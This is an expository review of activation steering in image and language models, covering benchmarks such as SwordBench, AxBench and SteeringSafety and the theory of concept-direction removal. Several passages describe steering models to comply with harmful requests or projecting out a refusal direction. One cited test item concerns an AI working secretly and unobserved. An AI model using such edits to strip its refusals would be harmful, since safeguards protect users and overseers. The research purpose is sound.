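# Testing inference-time steering in image and multimodal models

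## What steering is and what a test of it needs

Steering changes a trained neural network's outputs by editing its internal activations while it runs. The weights stay the same, so the network needs no retraining, and the effect ends when the editing stops. Most work on steering concerns language models, where researchers have used it to change how often a model refuses requests or what style it writes in. The same operation applies to image models, where the results are much easier to check because there is a right answer to whether a photograph shows a cat, while whether a paragraph has become more honest is often a matter of opinion.

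*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) is designed to use that advantage. This preprint presents a benchmark that compares methods on a fixed set of models, images and scores. Each method tries to remove a concept, such as a watermark or a hair colour, from what an image model has computed about a picture. The benchmark then measures how the model's predictions change.

### Representations and backbones

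Most of the image models discussed here are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout, in which the network adds a class token, a learned token that belongs to no patch. Each layer mixes information between the tokens, and the final class token serves as the output. Other encoders average the last layer's tokens instead. Either way, the whole image becomes a single vector h, its representation. In all three encoders that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, h has 768 numbers.

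That single vector makes testing much simpler. A language model spreads its meaning over a sequence of tokens, so anyone steering one must choose which tokens to edit and at which layer, and later layers may partly undo the edit (the "Hydra effect"). With an image encoder, a tester can edit h after the network has finished. But no further layer of the encoder processes the edited vector, so a good result doesn't show that the same edit would work halfway through the network.

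A frozen encoder that supplies h for other uses is called a backbone. A separate small model, the downstream classifier (one or two layers in SwordBench), learns the final task of turning h into a label such as "cat" or "malignant".

Three backbones recur in this literature, and what matters most about them here is whether they learned from text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images, each with a piece of text that accompanied it on the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both write their vectors into the same space. Training takes a batch of N images and their N texts. It raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the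 same way, 0 if they are perpendicular.)

This training also makes zero-shot classification possible, which means sorting images into classes without any labelled training examples for the task. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs it through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, gives the probability of each class. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. They also note that the procedure is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. A tester can therefore steer h in CLIP and read off the new label without a separate downstream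 classifier.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, has the same two-encoder design as CLIP but a different training objective. CLIP's loss weighs each image-text pair against all the others in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loss that judges separately whether each pair matches, mainly for efficiency. Much of the difference disappears at classification time because, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, users typically apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores over the candidate classes.

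Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images and no captions, arguing that captions only approximate what is in a picture. A student network receives one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, which receives another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it can't do zero-shot classification from class names, and every test of steering on it needs a downstream classifier.

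Comparisons between the three backbones need some care. Zaigrajew and colleagues picked versions with equal output length, so CLIP has a larger transformer than the other two, and their "SigLIP" is a checkpoint of its successor, SigLIP 2. A gap between two backbones in their results could come from the training data, the size or the objective.

### Three ways to change a representation

Steering requires a concept direction, a vector v of length 1 that represents one concept in the same space as h. Researchers compute v from examples, most simply by subtracting the average representation of images without the concept from that of images with it. Three common methods use v or something like it.

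*Addition* replaces h with h + αv. The number α is the steering strength, negative to weaken the concept and positive to strengthen it.

*Projection* replaces h with h − (v·h)v. The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and subtracting (v·h)v leaves no component in that direction.

Suppose an image's representation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and v = (1, 0). Then v·h = 3, and projection gives (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4). Addition with α = −2 gives (3, 4) − 2·(1, 0) = (1, 4), which still contains some of the concept. For a second image with less of the concept, h = (0.5, 4), projection again gives (0, 4), but the same addition gives (−1.5, 4), which overshoots zero. This happens because addition shifts every image by the same amount, while projection subtracts however much of the concept the image contains.

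Projection also has no α to choose, which is why Zaigrajew and colleagues use it throughout. Otherwise they would have had to tune α for each concept, and possibly for each score, with no agreed way of doing so. But projection assumes that zero is the right value for an image's component along v. If images without the concept have a component of, say, 1, projection changes them too.

To extend the toy example to zero-shot labels, suppose the text vectors of two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Before steering, h = (3, 4) has cosine similarity 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. After projection, the similarities are 0 and 1. The second class's score rises even though the edit added nothing along its text vector, because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of h and not on its length. A rise in a label's score is therefore weak evidence that steering has put that label's content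 into the representation.

The third operation uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites h as a sum of feature directions, each weighted by that feature's value. On any given image, nearly all the values are zero. The sparse autoencoders in SwordBench have 24,576 features, 32 times as many as h has numbers, and keep 64 of them active. To steer, one sets a chosen feature to a chosen value and rebuilds the representation. If feature j has direction d and value z, setting it to s adds (s − z)d to h, provided that one also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The operation is therefore another form of addition, in which the amount added depends on the image.

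Setting a feature to zero often gives a different result from projection, because the feature directions overlap. The autoencoder has 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, where at most 768 can be perpendicular to one another. Suppose it represents (3, 4) with one active feature, which has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The feature for our concept, with direction (1, 0), is then already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Projection along (1, 0) would still remove the 3. Which result is right depends on whether that 3 represents the concept or only the part of another feature that points the same way, and this can't be determined from the geometry alone.

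Joseph and colleagues set sparse autoencoder features to chosen values across all patches of an image. Zaigrajew and colleagues use sparse autoencoders only to obtain the direction v, which they then project out. The two studies' results therefore concern different interventions, even where both are described as steering with sparse autoencoders.

### From explaining classifiers to steering them

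The idea that a direction can carry a meaning is older than these models. In early word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". For image classifiers, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) is the standard reference. It examines, for example, how much a network's prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes.

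Kim and colleagues started with a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones; some of their sets had only 30 images. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, which is a concept direction in the sense used above. They then used a derivative to calculate how fast the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along that vector, and reported the share of zebra images for which the change was positive. Their purpose was to explain the network, and they did not change its computation. Steering moves the activations a full-sized step along the vector and runs the rest of the network on the result.

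They also noticed that any set of images yields a vector, even a random one, which is a problem for steering too. So they trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept a concept only if its scores consistently differed from 0.5, the score a meaningless direction would give.

Language-model researchers then used directions to control model behaviour. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and divides it into reading, which locates a concept such as honesty by contrasting inputs, and control, which edits activations to change behaviour. Both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store high-level concepts as directions. The survey finds much stronger evidence that this holds for some concepts than that it holds for all. It also notes that a network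 may pack more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, in which case an edit along one direction can have side effects on other concepts.

Zaigrajew and colleagues treat steering vectors from language research and the older concept activation vectors as the same thing, which seems right, since only their use differs. When steering returned to images, the aim changed again, this time mainly to removing bias. A classifier often relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, such as the water behind a waterbird. If the shortcut corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, deleting that direction may remove the bias.

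### The parts of a test

In SwordBench, printing the word "husky" in transparent letters over photographs of cats lowered accuracy on cats by 42% with CLIP, by 16% with SigLIP and not at all with DINOv2. The classifiers' training had made them sensitive to such text. To find out whether steering can restore the lost accuracy, a tester has to settle six things.

The *target concept* here is the printed word, not the dog. This is easy to get wrong because v captures whatever the examples share. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank images of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes.

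A test also needs *inputs with and without the concept*. The best are counterfactual pairs, two versions of one image that differ only in whether the concept is present. These are easy to make for a watermark, since software can add one to any photograph. Such pairs can't be photographed for a concept like a receding hairline, so tests on natural images usually compare different people, who also differ in other ways.

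A test has to state which v the *intervention* uses, which of the three operations it applies, at what strength, and at what point in the network. A tester who tries many strengths and reports the best one will overstate how well steering works for a user.

The *measured outcome* might be the predicted label, the probability of that label or, for a model that generates images, the image itself. Labels are the easiest to score. Joseph and colleagues compare CLIP's probabilities over thousands of words before and after steering, which shows how much the output changed but not whether the change was useful.

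Without a check for *side effects*, the test is trivial to pass. Replacing every h with zeros removes the information about the watermark, but it also removes the information about the cat. At the least, the tester should also steer the clean photographs and check whether the classifier still labels them correctly.

Last, a test needs a *comparison with no intervention*. If 90% of watermarked cats are classified as cats after steering, then steering helped if the figure was 54% before and hurt if it was 96%. A comparison with a random direction, similar to Kim's check, would also be useful, since a large enough push along almost any v may change a label.

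Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that v *detects* the concept, meaning that images with the watermark score higher on v·h than images without it. Testing this requires no steering. The second is that steering *changes the output*, so that the classifier no longer answers "husky", though it might now answer "pizza". The third is that steering *improves the task*, which requires the answer to be "cat" and clean photographs to keep their correct labels.

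Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the next. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that detection scores poorly predicted both side effects and how much accuracy steering restored. DINOv2, for example, lost no accuracy to the watermarks, so steering had none to restore, even with a direction that detected watermarked images perfectly. Steering that works as intended can also lower accuracy. If a photograph of a husky has "husky" printed on it, the watermark is a helpful hint, and removing it may make the model less accurate on such pictures.

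## Tests on language models and where their outcomes are ambiguous

Zaigrajew and colleagues moved to image encoders partly because they regard tests of steering on language models as ambiguous. This criticism is fair when the model writes free text that someone has to judge. In other tests, the model only chooses between answer A and answer B, which seems to leave nothing to interpret.

### Free text and a judge

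*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of getting a language model to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The team took the 500 concepts from the published feature descriptions of an existing set of sparse autoencoders. They steered two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each.

The team collected 144 training examples for each concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them by answering instructions while working in the concept, and Gemma wrote the other half by answering instructions as usual. Most of the methods learned from these examples. The exceptions were the basic sparse autoencoder method, whose directions already existed, and prompting, for which a language model wrote a prompt from the concept alone. The steered model then answered ten new instructions at 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini,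 as an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output), gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relating to the instruction and being fluent. For each concept, the team used five of the ten instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to compute the reported score.

A harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), combines the scores for concept, instruction and fluency. An answer with scores (2, 2, 1) gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below its ordinary average of 1.67. For (2, 2, 0) the formula would divide by zero. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the score, sets it to 0 in that case. An ordinary average would rank (2, 2, 0) above (1, 1, 1), with 1.33 against 1, but the harmonic mean reverses this order. The reversal makes sense because an unsteered model already writes fluent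 answers that leave the concept out, and a method shouldn't earn points for doing the same.

These results are averaged over both models and both layers. The detection column gives the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (best of three variants) | not tested | 0.741 |
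| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, which means telling the model in words to include the concept, beat every method that edits activations. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but could hardly steer the model. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and steering with images.

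Each answer gets a steering score of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Difference in means averages 0.239 even at the best strength for each concept, so at most 24% of its answers can have scored above 0.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of sparse autoencoders partly to inaccurate feature labels. A feature labeled "bridges", for example, may respond to something else. But when they ignored the labels and chose the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157, so better labels alone would probably not have made the method steer well.

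### A choice between two answers

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering without a judge, using 40 datasets of two-answer questions. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and offers (A) No and (B) Yes.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the trait and subtract the logit of the other answer. They do this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a line to the differences. The slope of the line is the input's *steerability*. The vector works as intended when the slope is positive and has the opposite effect when it is negative.

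The slopes varied widely between inputs, and in several datasets almost half were negative. An average hides this variation: if one input has a slope of 1.5 and another has a slope of −1, the average is 0.25, so the vector appears to work weakly on both inputs, although it works well on the first and has the opposite of the intended effect on the second.

Some of the variation came from the answer letters. The team had randomised which letter stood for the trait so that the vector couldn't just represent "answer A", but some datasets were still easier to steer when the right answer was A and others when it was B. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't fix this either, because the letter affects how far steering moves the model.

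The slopes do partly reflect real differences between datasets, though. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by steerability in two quite different models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Datasets on which steering worked well under the original prompt also tended to do well when the prompt changed, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

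Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation for why the same vector helps on one input and hurts on another. In their account, each input has an ideal shift from its current representation to that of a fluent answer containing the concept. A vector averaged over many inputs differs from this ideal shift. Because concept directions overlap, the difference also adds or removes a bit of other concepts, which can make the target concept easier or harder to bring out. They argue that the size of the difference can be estimated, but not whether it will help. If they are right, collecting cleaner examples won't eliminate the variation, and a test has to report the spread between inputs as well as the average.

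Tan and colleagues accept that free text is what ultimately matters, but they used multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively. They rely on earlier work which found that multiple-choice and free-text results usually agree, and that a model whose response begins with "A" mostly goes on to write something consistent with A. However, a single letter can't be repetitive or off topic, so a steering strength that ruins the model's prose could still score perfectly on multiple choice. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction score for every steering method. Free text is therefore needed to check whether the output is usable, even when multiple choice shows which way a vector pushes the model.

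### Side effects and stress tests

AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and relevance. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steers one safety-related behaviour at a time and then measures many others. Its summary measure, *entanglement*, is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area, so an unplanned improvement counts as much as an unplanned loss of the same size. If four such datasets change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 percentage points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7.1 points.

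The 2026 conference version of *SteeringSafety* covers nine areas with 18 datasets and applies five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The largest losses, up to 76%, were in social behaviours, a group that includes flattering the user and trying to prolong the conversation. Steering models to comply with harmful requests lowered their scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 21% to the right in some cases and up to 19% to the left in others. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in the 2025 version. A tester who only checked that the steered model could still answer exam questions would have missed nearly all of these changes.

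Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test whether a steering setup would work in practice, where nobody re-tunes it for each new prompt. They choose one steering strength per method on separate data and keep it fixed. The setup has to pass three gates. It must control the behaviour on ordinary inputs, leave scores on general benchmarks intact, and keep its control when the prompt changes. These changes include giving the model a role to play, rewriting the template around the question, and encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The worst result across the changes determines whether the setup passes the third gate. All the questions are multiple choice.

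On a dataset about refusing requests, all eight reported combinations of model and method failed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third. Steering can have an effect and still fail a gate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding a difference-in-means vector raised accuracy from 66% to 78% but failed the first gate, because that gate sets minimum values for several scores at once.

With the same method and model, encoding the prompts in Base64 cut the average probability of the target answer on a hallucination dataset from 0.78 to 0.49. That is about what guessing between two answers would give, so the model may have been unable to read the question. The score for the third gate divides the steered model's result under stress by its result without stress, so it can't distinguish a steering failure from a reading failure. Running the unsteered model on the same Base64 prompts would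 help to tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest of these suites, testing 23 methods on the two Gemma models. An LLM judge scores how clearly the concept appears, and eleven other scores measure side effects on areas such as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The team expresses each loss as a share of the score's full range and averages the eleven. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt on the activations. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12, or 12% of the range.

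No method that edits activations produced more of the concept than prompting without also causing more side effects. This result could depend on giving the eleven scores equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weights that concentrate on a few scores, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about one or two side effects might therefore reach a different conclusion. Users can also adjust the strength of steering, which they can't do with the prompting baseline, to get more of the concept if the side effects are acceptable.

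They also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with vectors trained on English. On the smaller model, most methods still produced the concept, but for 11 of 13 methods the answers followed the instruction less closely than in English.

### Five sources of ambiguity

Benchmarks define success differently, and which method does best depends on the definition. A-PSR beats prompting on the AxBench score but loses its advantage once the wider set of side effects is counted. One dataset in SteeringSafety records how often the model agrees with left-leaning opinions, and Siu and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily which direction to report as the higher score. Whether a shift on that dataset counts as damage depends on the reader's political views.

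Outcomes can be ambiguous even with exact scores. On the hallucination dataset used by Ding and colleagues, steering left the accuracy of Llama-2-13B-Chat at 58%, while the average probability of the target answer rose from 0.53 to 0.60. This is a failure by accuracy but a modest success by probability. Tan and colleagues use logit differences, which don't always track either measure. With two possible answers, raising the difference from 3 to 5 increases the target answer's probability from 95% to 99% and leaves the choice unchanged. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 is half as large a shift, but it increases the probability from 38% to 62% and flips the answer.

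AxBench scores also depend on the order in which the averages are taken. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) reran the AxBench prompting baseline on Gemma-2-2B in *MetaSteer* and report a score of 1.05, whereas Wu and colleagues reported about 0.7. One likely reason is that the totals in *MetaSteer* match the harmonic mean of the three average scores, not the average of each answer's harmonic mean. Suppose half the answers score (2, 2, 2) and the other half leave out the concept and score (0, 2, 2). Taking each answer's harmonic mean first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging the scores first gives (1, 2, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.5, so two papers could report scores of 1 and 1.5 for identical text.

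*The judge* is the most obvious possible source of ambiguity, but in AxBench it is fairly reliable. Yang and colleagues report that five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, and the human raters had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, so on this small sample the judge was about as good as another person.

This is reassuring about the judge but less so about whether its questions have clear answers. A correlation of 0.57 means that one person's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a human would leave the score of a single answer just as uncertain. Random disagreement matters less for averages over thousands of answers, but systematic preferences don't average out. AxBench has a possible source of such preferences, since GPT-4o-mini both wrote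 the positive training examples and judged the results. A method that learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's style may have scored higher because of it. Yang and colleagues used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the examples.

The judge's instructions are also narrow. It rates relevance by topic alone, regardless of coherence or usefulness, and rates fluency regardless of relevance. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, stays on topic and reads well can get full marks even if it is wrong. Human checks validate a judge only for the question they covered, so the AxBench ratings are no evidence about the separate models that Siu and colleagues use to detect harmful text and flattery. High accuracy against human labels can also mislead. If steering fails on nine answers out of ten, a judge that labels every answer "concept absent" is 90% accurate but misses every case where steering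 worked.

Testers of language models have to choose which tokens and which layer to edit, choices that an image tester with a single final vector doesn't face. Tan and colleagues edit only the last token before the answer, while most methods in SteeringSafety edit every token. In free text, steered words also become input for the words that follow, so a small early change can grow. Scores also vary by layer. In tests by Wu and colleagues, difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.158 at layer 31. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for single-layer edits in both models, although it is the weaker of the two layers for this method on the smaller model.

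These choices can make two benchmarks seem to contradict each other. Difference in means does badly in AxBench, yet SteeringSafety calls it consistently effective. The name refers only to a way of computing the direction, and the two benchmarks test different uses of it. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues add the vector at one layer to introduce a concept, whereas in SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues project it out at every layer, for example to stop a model from refusing.

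A tester can at least search for the best layer. Tan and colleagues did this on separate validation data and found that layer 13 of Llama-2-7B was best for many datasets. They then repeated the search for the datasets where steering worked worst, in case they needed a different layer. The same layer was best for almost all of them, so the choice of layer doesn't explain why steering failed on those datasets.

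Stronger steering generally adds more of the concept but does more harm to the rest of the answer. The benchmarks handle this trade-off differently. Wu and colleagues select a strength for each concept, using the judge's scores on half of the instructions. Ding and colleagues fix one strength per method. Yang and colleagues plot concept scores against side effects over the whole range of strengths, which gives the most information but no single score. Some of their other tests need one fixed strength, which they choose on the same examples they use for evaluation. They acknowledge that this may make the results slightly optimistic.

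AxBench avoids that optimism by scoring on fresh instructions. It still favors steering, since a real user would rarely tune the strength separately for every concept and prompting had no strength to tune, which makes prompting's lead more convincing. But five answers are not many for choosing among 14 strengths, so some concepts probably ended up with a poor one. SwordBench avoids this problem because projection has no strength to set.

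*Later layers may compensate for the change.* This is called the Hydra effect. Suppose a tester projects "refusal" out at layer 10. Layer 11 still receives the rest of the representation, and often the unedited representations of other tokens. If these contain enough clues that the request is harmful, later layers can compute "refusal" again and add it back. They may also counteract a vector that the tester added.

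If a model still refuses after steering, the refusal itself is clear, but possible compensation makes the reason for it uncertain. The direction may have been wrong, or it may have been right and later layers restored what the edit removed. Projecting the direction out at every layer, as Siu and colleagues do, leaves later layers little opportunity to restore it along the same direction, though they could still use another one. Comparing activations after the edit can also help. Ding and colleagues measure how much steering has changed the representation at a chosen observation layer. In one of their cases, the internal shift kept a consistent direction under stress but the behaviour still failed, so steering can fail even when the edit persists. None of these benchmarks measures how much of the failure in its results comes from compensation.

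### What is specific to language

Only some language model tests have ambiguous outcomes. Multiple-choice tests have exact outcomes, and two people who run the same test on the same model should get the same logits, though those outcomes may not predict what the model does in free text. For free text, the AxBench ratings suggest that a model judge can be about as reliable as a person, and that disagreement between people is the larger problem.

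Success is difficult to define and judge for any open-ended output. Someone who steers an image generator towards "happier" faces has to decide what a happy face is and who should rate it, and someone who steers a language model towards friendlier paragraphs faces the same problem. If either model's output is limited to a fixed set of labels, no judge is needed, but the tester still has to decide which labels and side effects matter.

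Anyone who edits inside a network has to choose a token and layer and deal with the Hydra effect, whatever the network processes. SwordBench avoids both problems by editing the encoder's final vector. Joseph and colleagues edit patches inside CLIP, so they still have to deal with them. Steering by addition also requires choosing a strength, for text and images alike.

Dependence on wording is specific to text input. The effect of a steering vector can change with the letter in front of an answer, the system prompt, the prompt template or the language of the question. An image encoder receives a photograph without any instructions, so this source of variation is absent, but it is present when a vision-language model receives a question along with the picture.

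Much of SwordBench's advantage therefore comes from having correct labels and one final vector to edit, and both are possible with text. A tester could encode labelled documents as single vectors, project a concept out of those vectors and check whether a classifier still sorts the documents correctly. None of the language benchmarks above tests steering this way.

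## What theory says about removing a concept direction

SwordBench edits one vector once, by projecting out v. Because the edit is so simple, algebra can show whether a linear classifier could still find the concept afterward, which is part of what the tests are meant to measure. The answer depends on the method used to compute v, and the directions that detect a concept best usually don't remove all of it.

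### Ways to compute the direction

Let m₁ be the average representation of the example images with the concept, and m₀ the average representation of those without it. Zaigrajew and colleagues compare 16 methods, most of them versions of the five below, and scale every result to length 1.

| Method | Direction before scaling |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | m₁ − m₀ |
| Linear classifier | w, where the classifier predicts "concept" if w·h + b > 0 |
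| First principal component | the direction along which all the examples, taken together, vary most |
| LAT | the first principal component of the differences (hᵢ − hⱼ)/‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, where image i has the concept and image j doesn't |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dq, where q gives each feature a weight and the columns of D are the feature directions |

The vector w is also called the classifier normal. Two common classifiers are the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. Each image is labelled t = 1 if it has the concept and t = −1 if it doesn't. The SVM's loss for each example is max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)), which is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−t(w·h + b))), which never reaches zero. Both also penalise long weight vectors.

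The first principal component is computed without the labels, so it matches the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) uses the labels to form pairs and takes the difference within each pair. With counterfactual pairs, this subtraction cancels most of what the two versions share, but SwordBench has to pair natural photographs at random. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which in LAT would discard the part that all the differences share.

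For sparse autoencoders, q can be the weights of a classifier trained on the feature values, or the difference between the two groups' average feature values. In the second case, Dq is the difference between the groups' average reconstructions, because decoding is linear. Dq therefore differs from the ordinary difference in means only by the difference between the groups' average reconstruction errors. Other versions first discard features that look noisy.

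### One method under three names

Two of the methods in SwordBench also give the difference in means. One is *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), a replacement for the SVM that was 46 times faster on average. It computes m₁ − m, where m is the average of all the examples. If the two groups are equally large, m = (m₁ + m₀)/2, so m₁ − m = (m₁ − m₀)/2. Scaling to length 1 removes the factor of a half.

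*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces PatCAV, a method meant to find a more accurate direction. PatCAV fits a line that predicts each number in h from the label y, which is 1 with the concept and 0 without. The slopes, Cov(h, y)/Var(y), form the direction. For equally large groups, the covariance is (m₁ − m₀)/4 and the variance is 1/4, so the direction is m₁ − m₀.

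The groups can differ in size, as long as the labels are yes-or-no. If a share p of the examples has the concept, FastCAV gives (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and in PatCAV a factor of p(1 − p) cancels.

Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed the equivalence when the three methods produced vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99. The same argument applies to the sparse autoencoder versions of FastCAV and difference in means, so the 16 methods yield only 13 different directions. Agreement between equivalent methods in the benchmark's results is therefore not independent confirmation.

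### What equal means guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that the class means are equal, m₁ = m₀, exactly when no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. A linear predictor outputs w·h + b, while a constant predictor gives the same output for every image. The theorem applies to the SVM and logistic regression because both use convex losses.

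One half of the proof assumes that the two group means, m₁ and m₀, are equal. Any linear predictor then has the same average output in both groups, w·m₁ + b = w·m₀ + b. With a convex loss, replacing a group's outputs with their average never raises the group's average loss (Jensen's inequality). A constant predictor that always outputs this average is therefore at least as good as the linear one.

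The other half assumes that the means differ. In logistic regression, the best constant predictor has w = 0. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is then −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), which is not zero, so a small step of w in the direction m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss.

Among projections that remove a single direction, only projecting out the difference in means, g = m₁ − m₀, meets the theorem's condition that the means be equal. Projecting out a unit vector v turns g into g − (v·g)v. If v = g/‖g‖, then (v·g)v = g and the difference becomes zero. If v is not parallel to g, the part of g perpendicular to v remains. This result applies to the images used to compute g.

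The guarantee covers average convex loss, so a linear classifier can still detect the concept accurately when the theorem applies. Suppose all images without the concept have the value 0 on some axis, while nine in ten images with it have the value 1 and the tenth has −9. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies, but a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies every image without the concept and 90% of those with it. SwordBench scores detection by AUROC and classifiers by accuracy, and the guarantee covers neither because neither is a convex loss.

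### Separating groups and equalising them

The normal vector of a linear classifier rarely points along g, the difference in means. If the noise in both groups is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier uses the direction Σ⁻¹g, known as Fisher's discriminant. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that this direction matches g if the noise has the same variance in every direction.

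Suppose h has two components and averages (−1, 0) over images without the concept and (1, 0) over images with it, so g = (2, 0). Within each group, both components have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then Σ⁻¹g = (2, −1.6)/0.36, which points along (1, −0.8).

The classifier gives weight to the second number, even though its average is the same in both groups, because subtracting part of it cancels some of the noise in the first. The group averages of h₁ − 0.8h₂ differ by 2, as they do for h₁ alone, but the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 instead of 1. This raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

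That weight on the second number is a problem for removal. Scaled to length 1, the classifier normal is about (0.78, −0.62), and its dot product with g is 1.56. Projecting out the normal leaves a gap of about (0.78, 0.98), with length 1.25, and a new classifier trained on the edited representations would reach an AUROC of 0.75. Projecting out (1, 0) instead leaves only the second number, which has the same distribution in both groups, so a new classifier would have an AUROC of 0.5.

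Pahde and colleagues found the same contrast in real image networks. They inserted artefacts into images, such as a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin cancer dataset, to see how the artefact alone changed each representation. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets, the difference in means was closer to these changes than the SVM normal was, although the SVM separated the groups better. Their measure somewhat favours the difference in means, because averaging the changes over many pairs gives a difference in means. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Even in a setup that made it as easy as possible to learn only the concept, their classifiers still used other features.

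### INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

If removing one direction leaves some of the concept behind, the removal can be repeated. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's normal, and repeats both steps on the result until classifiers can no longer predict the concept. In the example above, the second round removes the only direction left, and every image becomes (0, 0).

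In larger spaces, INLP still deletes considerably more dimensions than it needs to, though the excess is less extreme. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove part-of-speech information (such as whether a word is a noun or a verb) from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class. Their own method deleted 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection of the mean difference for removing gender from word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less, although INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

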